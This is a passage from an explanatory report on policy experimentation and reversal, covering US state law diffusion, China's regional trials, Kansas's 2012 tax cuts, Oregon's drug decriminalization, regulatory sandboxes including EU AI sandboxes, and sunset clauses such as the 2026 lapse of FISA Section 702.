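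Until the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. It still matters about as much, but party now matters more. In the 2010s, a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year would have had about a 7 percent chance if nearby states had adopted it unusually often. The chance would have been about 9 percent if one party controlled the state's government and that party's states had adopted the law unusually often. These are associations, but DellaVigna and Kim also found that, since 1990, a party taking full control of a state has raised the yearly chance of adopting laws that lean its way by about 2 percentage points. Between 1950 and 1989, taking full control had no such effect.

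Party control seems to matter apart from what voters want. When DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, the estimate for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. The expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act shows the same pattern in a single policy. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 percent later, yet many Republican states refused, although more of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, with less generous federal funding, a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

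DellaVigna and Kim could not observe how well most of the 602 laws worked. In the smaller set that economists had evaluated, partisanship influenced the spread of effective and ineffective laws alike. States may still learn from results, but they seem to learn more readily from states run by the same party.

### Who runs the experiments

*The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) argues that state officials are often poorly placed to invent policies. They have small budgets, short legislative sessions and limited expertise, and they can lose votes if a policy fails. Interest groups and national advocacy organizations do much of the work by writing model laws, supplying research and pressuring legislators.

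Iowa's restrictions on public-sector unions are one example. In the 2016 elections, Republicans won full control of the state for the first time in nearly two decades. They soon passed a bill that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates model laws. A national network of think tanks published briefs supporting the bill, and Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, campaigned for it with mailings and advertisements.

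This partly solves the free-riding problem, because a national group benefits when a law spreads and can pay to design it. But such a group usually wants its policy adopted wherever it has influence, so it has little reason to wait for the first state's results or to publicize bad ones. The 602 laws fit this account fairly well, though DellaVigna and Kim leave open how much of the change is due to lobbyists, party rules or ready-made bills.

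### Regional trials in China

A central government can avoid free-riding by ordering regions to experiment. China has done this on a very large scale. Ministries in Beijing have started trials in selected localities and then decided whether to extend them. *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), by Shaoda Wang and David Yang, covers more than 600 such trials since 1980.

More than 80 percent of the trials took place in localities richer than average. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to incentives, since officials who help choose the sites can gain from a successful trial. A policy that works in a prosperous city, with plenty of trained staff and tax revenue, may do much less in a poor county.

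Local leaders with good prospects of promotion also put extra resources into making the policy succeed during a trial. Once the policy became national, they could not keep this up, or other places could not match it. Choosing the sites by lottery would not solve this problem, because the result would still depend on who carried out the policy and how hard they tried, as it did with Kenya's contract teachers.

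Both biases tend to make a policy look better than it will be nationwide. A government could correct for them by choosing sites at random and recording what each locality spends. Wang and Yang found that China's central government did not fully allow for either bias, so the results of its many experiments are systematically too optimistic.

### The Kansas tax cuts, 2012–2017

American states rarely reverse a law after trying it. DellaVigna and Kim note that repeals are so rare that the main database on the spread of state laws does not record them. Kansas is one of the clearer exceptions.

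Kansas governor Sam Brownback called the tax cuts he signed in May 2012 a "real live experiment." From January 2013, they lowered the top rate of state income tax from 6.45 to 4.9 percent and exempted the business profits that many owners report on their personal tax returns. Brownback expected faster growth. In the year to June 2014, the general fund's receipts fell by about $700 million, or 11 percent. They fell partly because taxpayers had moved income into 2012 to avoid a federal tax rise, but revenue stayed weak afterwards.

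Employment in Kansas grew more slowly than in the country as a whole, but this is a poor test because low farm and oil prices also hurt the state. Tax returns give better evidence. *The Impact of State Taxes on Pass-Through Businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2019) found that people responded to the exemption mainly by relabelling their income, with little sign of additional real economic activity.

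On 6 June 2017 the legislature overrode Brownback's veto and repealed the main cuts. His own party held both chambers, but voters had replaced several of his allies the year before. The repeal ended the business exemption and raised the top rate to 5.7 percent starting in 2018, and revenue recovered. The correction came roughly three years after the shortfall became obvious, and it required an election and a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

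The repeal did not restore the tax system of 2012. The top rate remained below its old level, and a 2015 sales tax increase meant to fill the gap stayed in force. Kansas had also taken money from its highway fund and postponed pension contributions, and later budgets had to cover those shortfalls. Political demand for lower taxes continued, and in 2025 legislators overrode another governor's veto to start moving towards a flat rate of 4 percent. This time, each cut depends on revenue exceeding a set level, which suggests that legislators learned something from the first attempt.

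### Drug decriminalization in Oregon, 2021–2024

Oregon's experiment was harder to interpret. In November 2020, 58 percent of voters approved Measure 110, which, from 1 February 2021, removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs. Police could issue a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. The measure also directed cannabis tax revenue to treatment and other services.

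The penalties ended at once, but much of the money for services did not reach providers until the second half of 2022, and the hotline received about 120 calls in its first 15 months. For a year and a half, Oregon was testing decriminalization without most of the treatment voters had been promised.

Over the same period, deaths from unintentional opioid overdoses rose from 280 in 2019 to 956 in 2022. The rise began before the measure took effect, and fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, was spreading through the western states at the time. Researchers disagreed about how much the law contributed. Spencer (2023), in *Does Drug Decriminalization Increase Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths?*, estimated that it caused 182 additional deaths in 2021. Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, found no association between the law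 and fatal overdoses once they accounted for the arrival of fentanyl. The later study better addresses the most obvious rival explanation, but neither can settle the law's effect, because they cover only one state during a large change in the drug supply.

Public drug use had become a major political issue, and in March 2024, while researchers still disagreed, legislators passed a bill that made possession a misdemeanour again from 1 September, with up to 180 days in jail. The new law encourages counties to offer treatment instead of prosecution, but they can decline, so what happens to a person caught with drugs depends partly on where they are arrested. The treatment funding from cannabis taxes continued.

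Oregon replaced Measure 110, its drug decriminalization law, with a system that combined old penalties with new services. This is closer to retraining an AI system than to rolling it back, and the new combination had no track record in the state. Other states considering decriminalization can learn from the repeal that Oregon's voters and legislators lost patience with the policy, but not that it causes deaths.

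### The dispute over state AI laws

States can serve as policy laboratories only if their laws differ. In 2025 Congress considered removing much of that variation in AI law through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The House passed a budget bill in May that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the provision.

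In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts, Congress and how many states weaken or drop their laws.

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules, and that a large state's rules can in practice bind developers everywhere. The same objection applied to Vermont's food labels, and it is stronger for software, which crosses state lines more easily than food. The harm from preemption depends on its timing. In Callander and Harstad's model, the federal government imposes a single policy after the states have run their trials, so it can choose one that worked. A ten-year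 moratorium would have come before most state AI laws had produced any results.

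## Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox changes the rules for only a few firms, whereas a state that tries out a new law applies it to everyone inside its borders. Each firm in the sandbox may test a product on real customers for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, announced the first sandbox in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022).

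Start-ups like regulatory sandboxes because selling financial services without authorization is generally illegal in Britain, and it is often unclear how existing rules apply to a new kind of product. Investors hesitate to fund a firm that the regulator might later shut down.

### The steps of the UK scheme

Suppose a start-up with an app that gives automated pension advice applies online to the FCA's sandbox. FCA staff first check whether it is eligible. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five conditions: the product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready to test, and the firm must need the regulator's support. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, this check takes two to three weeks, and a panel of senior officials then spends 8 to 12 weeks on the applications that pass. Applicants can't appeal. CMS Law-Now's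 *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reported that the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants in the first year.

A case officer then helps the firm prepare the test and arrange its legal basis. The FCA has five tools for this. It can give an informal steer on how the rules probably apply, or more formal guidance specific to the firm. It can also waive or change its own rules for the firm, but not an Act of Parliament. In a "no enforcement action" letter, the FCA states that it does not expect to discipline the firm for unexpected problems if the firm keeps to the agreed terms. A firm that has no licence needs a restricted authorization, which permits only the agreed test.

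The testing plan limits the number of customers and the length of the test, which is normally about six months. The firm sends the FCA regular reports on the technology's development and whether it is meeting its compliance targets (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, 2020). It also needs an exit plan, so that it can stop the test at any point with as little harm as possible to existing customers.

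Within three months of finishing its test, the firm submits a final report. If the test went well, the firm asks the FCA to remove the restrictions and becomes fully authorized. If not, it can rework the product or withdraw it. Most firms that received a restricted authorization in the first year later received full authorization, and 90 percent of the firms that completed the first round of tests were moving toward a wider launch.

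On this timetable, a firm needs nine or ten months from application to the end of the test, plus the time the FCA takes to grant the authorization. A staged release of an AI model takes hours or weeks.

### What a failed test leaves behind

The permission is easy to reverse. A restricted authorization covers only the test, so a firm that does nothing afterwards gains no right to sell its product widely. The FCA doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous, because the firm has to apply for broader permission. Most public policies, by contrast, continue until somebody acts to end them.

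The customers' losses are harder to undo. Someone who moved a pension on the app's advice and lost money does not get it back when the firm leaves the sandbox. The FCA therefore looks for safeguards and a way of compensating customers before it admits a firm. A "no enforcement action" letter protects the firm only from the FCA, so customers keep their claims against the firm. Customers of an authorized firm can usually complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. But the firm may be unable to pay if it has run out of money, as start-ups often do. A separate compensation scheme covers some products, but not all, when a firm fails.

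Limits on the test make redress more realistic. If the plan allows 500 customers to invest up to £1,000 each, they can lose at most £500,000 of their investments in total, and the regulator can ask the firm to show that it could repay that much. A staged software release limits harm in the same way.

### Do sandbox firms raise more money?

The best evidence on the UK scheme concerns investment. Cornelli and colleagues gathered data on the money that British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA admitted 118 firms to the sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms the FCA chose later. Comparing sandbox firms with all other firms would have been misleading, because the FCA picks promising firms, which would probably raise more money anyway.

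Suppose firms in an early group raised an average of £1 million in the year before they entered the sandbox and £1.5 million in the year after. Over the same period, the average for firms that had not yet entered rose from £1 million to £1.3 million. Under this method, the sandbox's estimated effect is the first increase minus the second, or £0.2 million.

Cornelli and colleagues found that entering the sandbox increased the capital a firm raised over the next two years by about 15 percent, or $700,000, and increased its probability of raising capital by 50 percent. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same increase in capital. According to the abstract of a revised version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), entry also improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

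The entry dates were not random. A firm might apply when it is ready to look for investors, in which case it would raise more money after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that early and late entrants had followed different trends before entry, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The data cover a full two years after entry only for the first two groups.

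Most of the extra money came in the first two quarters after entry, and after a year the effect was small and statistically insignificant. A test lasts about six months, so investors were mostly responding to the firm's admission rather than its results. Cornelli and colleagues interpret admission as a certificate of quality. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which are hard for outsiders to judge, and entry brought in more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, so part of the benefit probably came from the case officer's advice.

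Hellmann and colleagues are more sceptical about the benefit to participants. Sandbox firms did better than similar firms outside, but no better after the sandbox than before it, which suggests that the FCA had mainly selected good firms. Their fundraising study covered only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched firms. By the sample-size rule for randomized trials, a comparison that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more, although repeated observations of each firm help somewhat. They also followed firms for up to three years before and after entry, so averaging could have hidden a six-month burst of investment.

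They did find gains for other firms. After one start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered its industry and existing ones raised more money, possibly because competitors can copy what a pioneer has worked out with the regulator. For example, the first regulated crowdfunding platform for company shares agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. But sandbox firms came from unusually busy industries, some of which may have been about to grow anyway. Only about 5 percent of industries had a sandbox firm, yet those industries contained about half of the fast-growing start-ups in the data.

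### Testing the product more than the rule

These findings don't show whether customers were better off, because a firm can attract investors and survive while selling a poor product. Cornelli and colleagues say the scheme was too new for them to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability. Neither study measures whether the FCA changed any of its rules because of what it saw in the sandbox.

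A sandbox is a poor way to test whether a rule is good. To test a rule, a regulator would relax it for randomly chosen firms and compare their customers with those of firms still bound by it. The FCA instead chooses firms it considers promising, agrees separate terms with each and gives each a case officer. If a product does well, the reason could be the adjusted rule, the case officer's advice or the quality of the firm. A sandbox also cannot show what would happen if every firm had the same freedom and nobody was watching closely. The Kenyan contract teachers stopped having an effect when a different organization took over the scheme, and a relaxed rule that looked safe in a sandbox could similarly prove unsafe outside it.

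A sandbox can help a regulator learn a lot about an unfamiliar product before millions of people use it. The regulator may find that a rule makes no sense in a new setting, but still has to decide whether to change the rule for everyone.

### AI sandboxes in the European Union

Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires each of the 27 member states to set up at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. Firms are not required to use one. A developer agrees a plan with a national authority and then builds, trains or tests its AI system under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. The authority explains what the Act requires and writes an exit report, which the developer can use as evidence that its system complies.

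The authority must make sure that the developer deals with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently. Developers remain liable for damage to other people, but the authority may not fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the plan and its guidance in good faith. The UK sandbox also protects firms from action by the regulator but not from claims by people they harm.

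The Act's aims include helping regulators learn from evidence, but most of the sandbox arrangement is meant to help developers comply with existing rules. Spain, the first country to open a sandbox under the Act, began in 2025 with 12 "high-risk" AI systems, the category of permitted products that face the Act's strictest duties. That December, its authority used what it had learned to publish compliance guidelines, which explain the law but do not change it.

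Most EU governments were slow to set up sandboxes. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The count covers 26 of the 27 member states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Commission published no draft of the detailed rules until December 2025. National authorities had to design their schemes and recruit staff without knowing exactly what the Commission would require.

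In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to move the deadline to August 2027. Only one country had a working sandbox by then, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

National sandboxes may also differ in strictness. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that developers may choose the most lenient one. To address this, the amending law allowed the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox alongside the national ones.

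### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's sandbox for legal services provides a count of customers' complaints, which the British studies lack. The Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened it in August 2020. American states generally allow only lawyers to own law firms or give legal advice. The court wanted to see whether relaxing these rules would bring affordable help to people who go without a lawyer, so it let firms take on outside owners or use non-lawyers and software to provide services.

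*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 the scheme had received 105 applications and 51 firms held an authorization. The firms had provided 76,216 services and clients had made 14 complaints, about one for every 5,400 services. The paper gives a rate of one in 4,011, which does not match these totals. Nine complaints concerned one of the three harms that the scheme tracks: a wrong legal result, a failure to use a legal right, and the purchase of an unnecessary service. Officials also audited three firms and found no substantial harm.

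The low number of complaints is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers, and clients can complain only about mistakes they notice. Wills and other end-of-life planning were among the most common services, and an error in a will may go unnoticed until the client has died.

The figures also provide little evidence about the most unusual kinds of provider. Lawyers and their employees, sometimes using form-filling software, delivered about four-fifths of the services. The court authorized only one firm to work with little or no involvement from lawyers, and that firm withdrew without serving anyone.

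### How Utah narrowed the scheme

Cornett and colleagues note that the court had planned a two-year pilot but extended it to seven years in May 2021 because two years was too short to judge the effects. In March 2023 the court limited the scheme to firms whose services would help close the gap in access to justice, and a long pause in new applications followed. The ABA Journal's *New rules issued for Utah's regulatory sandbox program* reported that later rules required applicants to show that they would reach underserved people in Utah and excluded national companies with few customers there. Officials rejected roughly 90 percent of applications in this second phase.

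In February, a committee that the Utah Supreme Court (2026) set up to review the scheme reported that some firms from outside Utah had exploited the relaxed rules to market themselves, often without clear benefit to people in the state. It also found that no firm with non-lawyer owners had yet shown a measurable effect on access to justice. Narrowing the sandbox corrected it while it was still running, which is a point in its favour. But entrepreneurs and investors lost interest as the rules kept changing.

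In August the committee's AI group drafted a proposal to permanently exempt legal software from the ban on practising law without a licence, provided the software carried certain disclaimers. A sandbox should produce results like this, but most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The group looked at two other states that had already adopted similar policies. According to the draft for the Utah Supreme Court, the sandbox opened before any major generative AI model was available to the public. When such models arrived, people began using them for legal questions without waiting for authorization. One early applicant, SixFifty, now works entirely outside the sandbox and tells users that its service is not legal advice.

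The draft also lists a shortage of staff as a cause. Two full-time employees and a volunteer board ran most of the scheme, with no technology experts to help them vet applications. A separate Utah office that runs a sandbox for AI products has five employees and has regulated only three firms since May 2024. Supervising 51 firms that closely would be very expensive.

### What could return in 2027

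Utah's legal sandbox is due to end in the autumn of 2027. Under the Utah Supreme Court's original order, it expires unless the court expressly continues it. In May 2026, the court's committee was considering options that included letting the old rules return in full, allowing outside ownership broadly, allowing it only for firms that improve access to justice, and creating a new rule with conditions based on risk. The committee had not decided on ownership.

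Expiry would restore the old ownership rule word for word, but around 19 firms held waivers from it in May 2026. Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records, told the committee that it had recently raised $5 million and needed outside owners to pay for its engineers. It said that without a waiver, a firm like it could split into a law practice and a separate service company. Rasa had left the sandbox by the August draft. Other firms with outside owners would have to restructure, buy them out or stop offering legal services in Utah.

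## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Similarly, Utah's legal sandbox will end in 2027 unless the state's Supreme Court decides to keep it. In 1798 the US Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. That law expired on 3 March 1801, the date Congress had set when passing it.

Most laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them, so people who think a law has failed have to find the votes to end it. A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, which moves that burden to the people who want to keep it.

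### How the default changes the outcome

Suppose a bill becomes law only if the House, the Senate and the President all agree, so Congress cannot override a veto. Both chambers support a job-training programme, but the President wants to end it. If the programme is permanent, ending it requires a repeal bill, which both chambers refuse to pass, so it continues. If the programme has a sunset clause and everyone's preferences are the same, keeping it requires a renewal bill, which the President vetoes, so it ends.

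| Bodies that favour the programme | Permanent law | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Continues | Continues |
| Two | Continues | Ends |
| One | Continues | Ends |
| None | Ends | Ends |

The default matters whenever the three bodies disagree. A permanent programme survives unless all three oppose it, while a programme with a sunset clause survives only if all three support it. If each body favours the programme with probability q, independently of the others, the chances of survival are 1 − (1 − q)³ for the permanent programme and q³ for the one with a sunset clause. At q = 0.5, these are 87.5 percent and 12.5 percent. Even at q = 0.8, the programme with a sunset clause survives only about 51 percent of the time, against 99 percent for the permanent one. The gap is smaller when one party controls all three bodies, because their views then tend to coincide. It is larger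 when legislation faces more hurdles, such as the 60 votes out of 100 that most bills need to get past a filibuster in the US Senate.

Supporters can save a programme from expiring by making concessions to an opponent. Suppose the programme is worth 10 to the House and 6 to the Senate, but leaves the President worse off by 1. The two chambers would together lose 16 if it expired, so they gain by offering the President something worth more than 1 to him, such as an unrelated bill he wants. He can hold out for much more than 1 because they have so much to lose. Even when all three want to keep the programme, one of them can threaten to block it to win a concession. If the others refuse, the programme may expire.

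### Gersen's case and the lobbying objection

The law professor Jacob Gersen defended sunset clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A legislature facing a new problem usually knows little about how well a law will work, and a temporary law lets it act immediately and decide again once it knows more. Gersen thought this was especially useful for newly recognized risks. Legislators may overreact after a frightening event, and a permanent law preserves the overreaction. An expiry date also gives the legislature some power over the agency that runs a programme. The agency knows more about the results than the legislature does, but it needs the legislature's votes to continue.

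A temporary law is often easier to pass, since its opponents have less to lose. But its supporters have to assemble a majority again at every renewal, so it may take more work overall. Gersen favoured a presumption for temporary laws only in particular areas, such as responses to new risks.

One objection is that recurring deadlines give lobbyists regular work. Rebecca Kysar, another law professor, made this argument about tax law in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006). A company that benefits from an expiring tax break has to lobby for each extension, and legislators can expect campaign contributions each time. Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, let it lapse for a year in the 1990s, and made it permanent only in 2015. Few legislators wanted to abolish the credit, so the repeated deadlines did little to test whether it worked.

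But lobbyists also pay for permanent laws. If a tax break saves a company $10 million a year and the company discounts future money at 5 percent, a permanent break is worth $200 million today and a five-year break is worth about $43 million. An endless series of five-year renewals is also worth $200 million, so a sunset clause need not increase the total the company is willing to spend. It does let later legislators collect a share, and the company has to pay for a new campaign for each renewal.

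### Texas: a review before every deadline

Since 1977, Texas law has given most state agencies an expiry date. An agency ceases to exist on that date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission reviews the agency first. The lieutenant governor appoints five senators and one member of the public to the commission, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and another member of the public (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Sunset in Texas*, 2025).

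The agencies in the current round published evaluations of their own work in September 2025. The commission's staff have until January 2027 to examine them, invite confidential comments from the public and publish their recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing on each agency and votes on its own recommendations at a second meeting. It reports to the legislature in February 2027, and legislators decide by June, when their regular session ends. If no bill passes, the agency is abolished, though it can keep operating for up to a year while it winds down. The legislature can also move the agency's work elsewhere.

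The schedule lists 134 agencies and other bodies for review over the next 12 years, an average of about 22 every two years. A few of them, including agencies created by the state constitution, go through a review but can't be abolished this way. Most courts and universities are outside the system.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has completed 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and another 54 by transferring their work or merging them with other bodies. That is about one outright abolition for every 14 reviews, though the ratio is rough because an agency can come up for review several times.

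Most reviews change an agency and leave it in place, which makes them more like retraining than rollback. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. An agency survives only if its bill passes, so the bill can include reforms that might never get a vote on their own. In 2025, for example, legislators used the prison department's bill to require a long-term plan for its buildings.

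The Sunset Advisory Commission also credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission, though these are its own figures and include forecasts. In 2025 the legislature told the prison department to plan how to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner. The commission's staff estimated that this would save more than $147 million over five years, but it is too early to know whether it will.

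Abolishing an agency does not always end its work. Texas's Sunset Advisory Commission found that the board of the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in running the agency. In 2025 the legislature let the agency expire by declining to pass its sunset bill, but a separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. The lottery faces another, narrower review in the 2028–29 budget period.

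The system has also given holdouts the leverage that critics describe. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire along with four smaller boards. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back the bill to extend the boards because he wanted to force action on property taxes and on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session, where legislators extended the boards and the bathroom bill failed.

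### Why other states gave up

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, with support from Common Cause, a citizens' group that campaigned for more accountable government. *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience by the political scientist Richard Kearney, found that 36 states had adopted such laws by 1981 and that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended them.

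Reviews took a lot of legislators' and staff time, and few agencies disappeared. Many states started with small licensing boards, such as those for barbers. Ending one saved almost nothing, and the boards had organized professions to defend them. Texas kept its system partly because it paid for permanent staff and used the reviews to reform agencies as well as abolish them.

In 2019 a renewal failed by accident in Idaho, and a sunset clause meant to strengthen the legislature instead let the governor decide which regulations survived that year. Most of the state's regulations expire each year unless the legislature extends them, and it had always passed a routine bill to do so. That April the two chambers disagreed over their powers to reject new rules and adjourned without passing the bill. More than 8,000 pages of regulations were due to expire on 1 July. The governor, Brad Little, chose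 which rules to let expire and had agencies reissue the rest as temporary rules.

### The lapse of Section 702

The most important recent lapse in the United States was that of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It let intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad through American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. Some targets communicated with Americans, whose messages ended up in the same databases, and the FBI and other agencies could search for those messages without a warrant. Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new date at every renewal.

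The latest sunset date was 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House wanted a long renewal, but other Republicans who demanded more privacy protection helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one. Congress then extended the deadline to 30 April, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported.

On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal. To win over holdouts, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on the central bank issuing a digital currency, which had nothing to do with foreign surveillance. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) noted that the Senate's Republican leader had already called the ban unacceptable. The Senate sent back a short extension instead, and the House passed it by 261 to 111. News reports called it a 45-day extension, although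 the new deadline, 12 June, was 43 days after the old one.

President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who might have supported a renewal refused to vote for one while Pulte was in line to run the intelligence agencies. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's three-year bill. On 11 June House leaders tried to pass a three-week extension under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Townhall, *Foreign Surveillance Vote Fails in House Despite Trump's Push for Extension*, 2026). The extension needed 278 votes and failed 198 to 218. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it (Guldogan, *US House rejects short-term extension of surveillance law*, 2026).

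House members left Washington until 23 June, and Section 702 lapsed at midnight on Friday 12 June, for the first time since its creation. Unlike the arguments over warrants, the disputes over the digital currency and Pulte's appointment were not about the surveillance itself. A legislator who cared about either issue could still use the deadline to demand a concession, as the President does in the job-training example.

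### Why the surveillance continued

The agencies went on collecting messages after the lapse because the court's permission had a separate expiry date. Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the government's rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data, but not the individual targets. The rules are set out in a document called a certification, and each approval lasts up to one year. The court approved the latest certification in March 2026, according to lawmakers and congressional aides, though the order is still secret.

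The 2008 law that created Section 702 also included a transition rule for when it ends. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) quotes the rule, under which any existing order or directive "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, about nine months after Section 702 lapsed in June.

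Before the lapse, some phone companies had indicated that they might stop cooperating because customers could sue them for handing over data. But the transition rule also preserves their protection from such lawsuits, and the court can still order them to comply. In 2008, after an earlier, temporary surveillance law expired, the court decided that it could still enforce orders issued before the expiry.

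When the certification expires, the government will generally have to go back to the older part of FISA, which requires a separate court application for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Many current targets would not meet that standard, and the agencies could not realistically prepare hundreds of thousands of applications. On 6 June, before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap.

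### The dispute in December 2026

Section 702 was still lapsed in early December, and collection was continuing. Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared companies would stop complying.

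As a result of the November elections, Democrats will control Congress from January, and supporters of a warrant requirement expect more votes for it then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes an effort by Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, to renew the law before January. Warner said the only way to do it in 2026 was to attach it to a larger bill. The obvious candidate is the annual defence bill.

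Attaching the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill would weaken the sunset clause, because a member of Congress who wanted a warrant requirement could no longer vote against the renewal without voting against the whole defence bill. A coalition of campaign groups asked congressional leaders on 12 November not to attach it (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). On 2 December the defence bill was still in final negotiations, and leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary dated 4 December, reported no agreement on whether to include the renewal.

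Earlier deadlines had produced some reform. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches about Americans into law. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The deadline doesn't fully explain the drop since 2022, because the FBI had approval rules before Congress made them law. But the renewal made it harder for a later FBI director to drop those rules.

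### The assault weapons ban, 1994–2004

Some sunset clauses end a law completely. In September 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic guns, and magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep and resell the guns and magazines they already owned. The expiry date helped the bill's supporters win enough votes to pass it.

The US federal ban on assault weapons expired on 13 September 2004. Six months earlier, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but the bill's sponsors then opposed the amended bill and it failed. The House never voted on a renewal. President George W. Bush said he would sign one, but he did not press Congress to pass it. A permanent ban would almost certainly have survived, because a majority of senators supported renewal and the President was willing to sign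 it.

After ten years the politics had changed, but researchers could not yet say how well the ban had worked. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), a report for the Justice Department's research agency, Christopher Koper and colleagues found that criminals were using the banned guns less often. These guns had been used in only a small share of gun crimes even before the ban, so any effect on total violence was likely to be small. The large magazines mattered more because they fit many other guns. But Americans already owned tens of millions of them, importers had legally brought in millions more made before the ban, and their use in crime had not clearly fallen by 2004. Koper and colleagues thought the effect of the magazine ban, the part of the law most likely to reduce deaths, might take years longer to appear.

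### The 2017 tax cuts

In December 2017 Republicans cut income taxes for most American households until the end of 2025 and cut the corporate tax rate permanently. They passed the law through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote hurdle but makes it hard to add to deficits beyond a set period, usually ten years. They set the household cuts to expire early to keep the law within that limit, not so that a later Congress could study the results.

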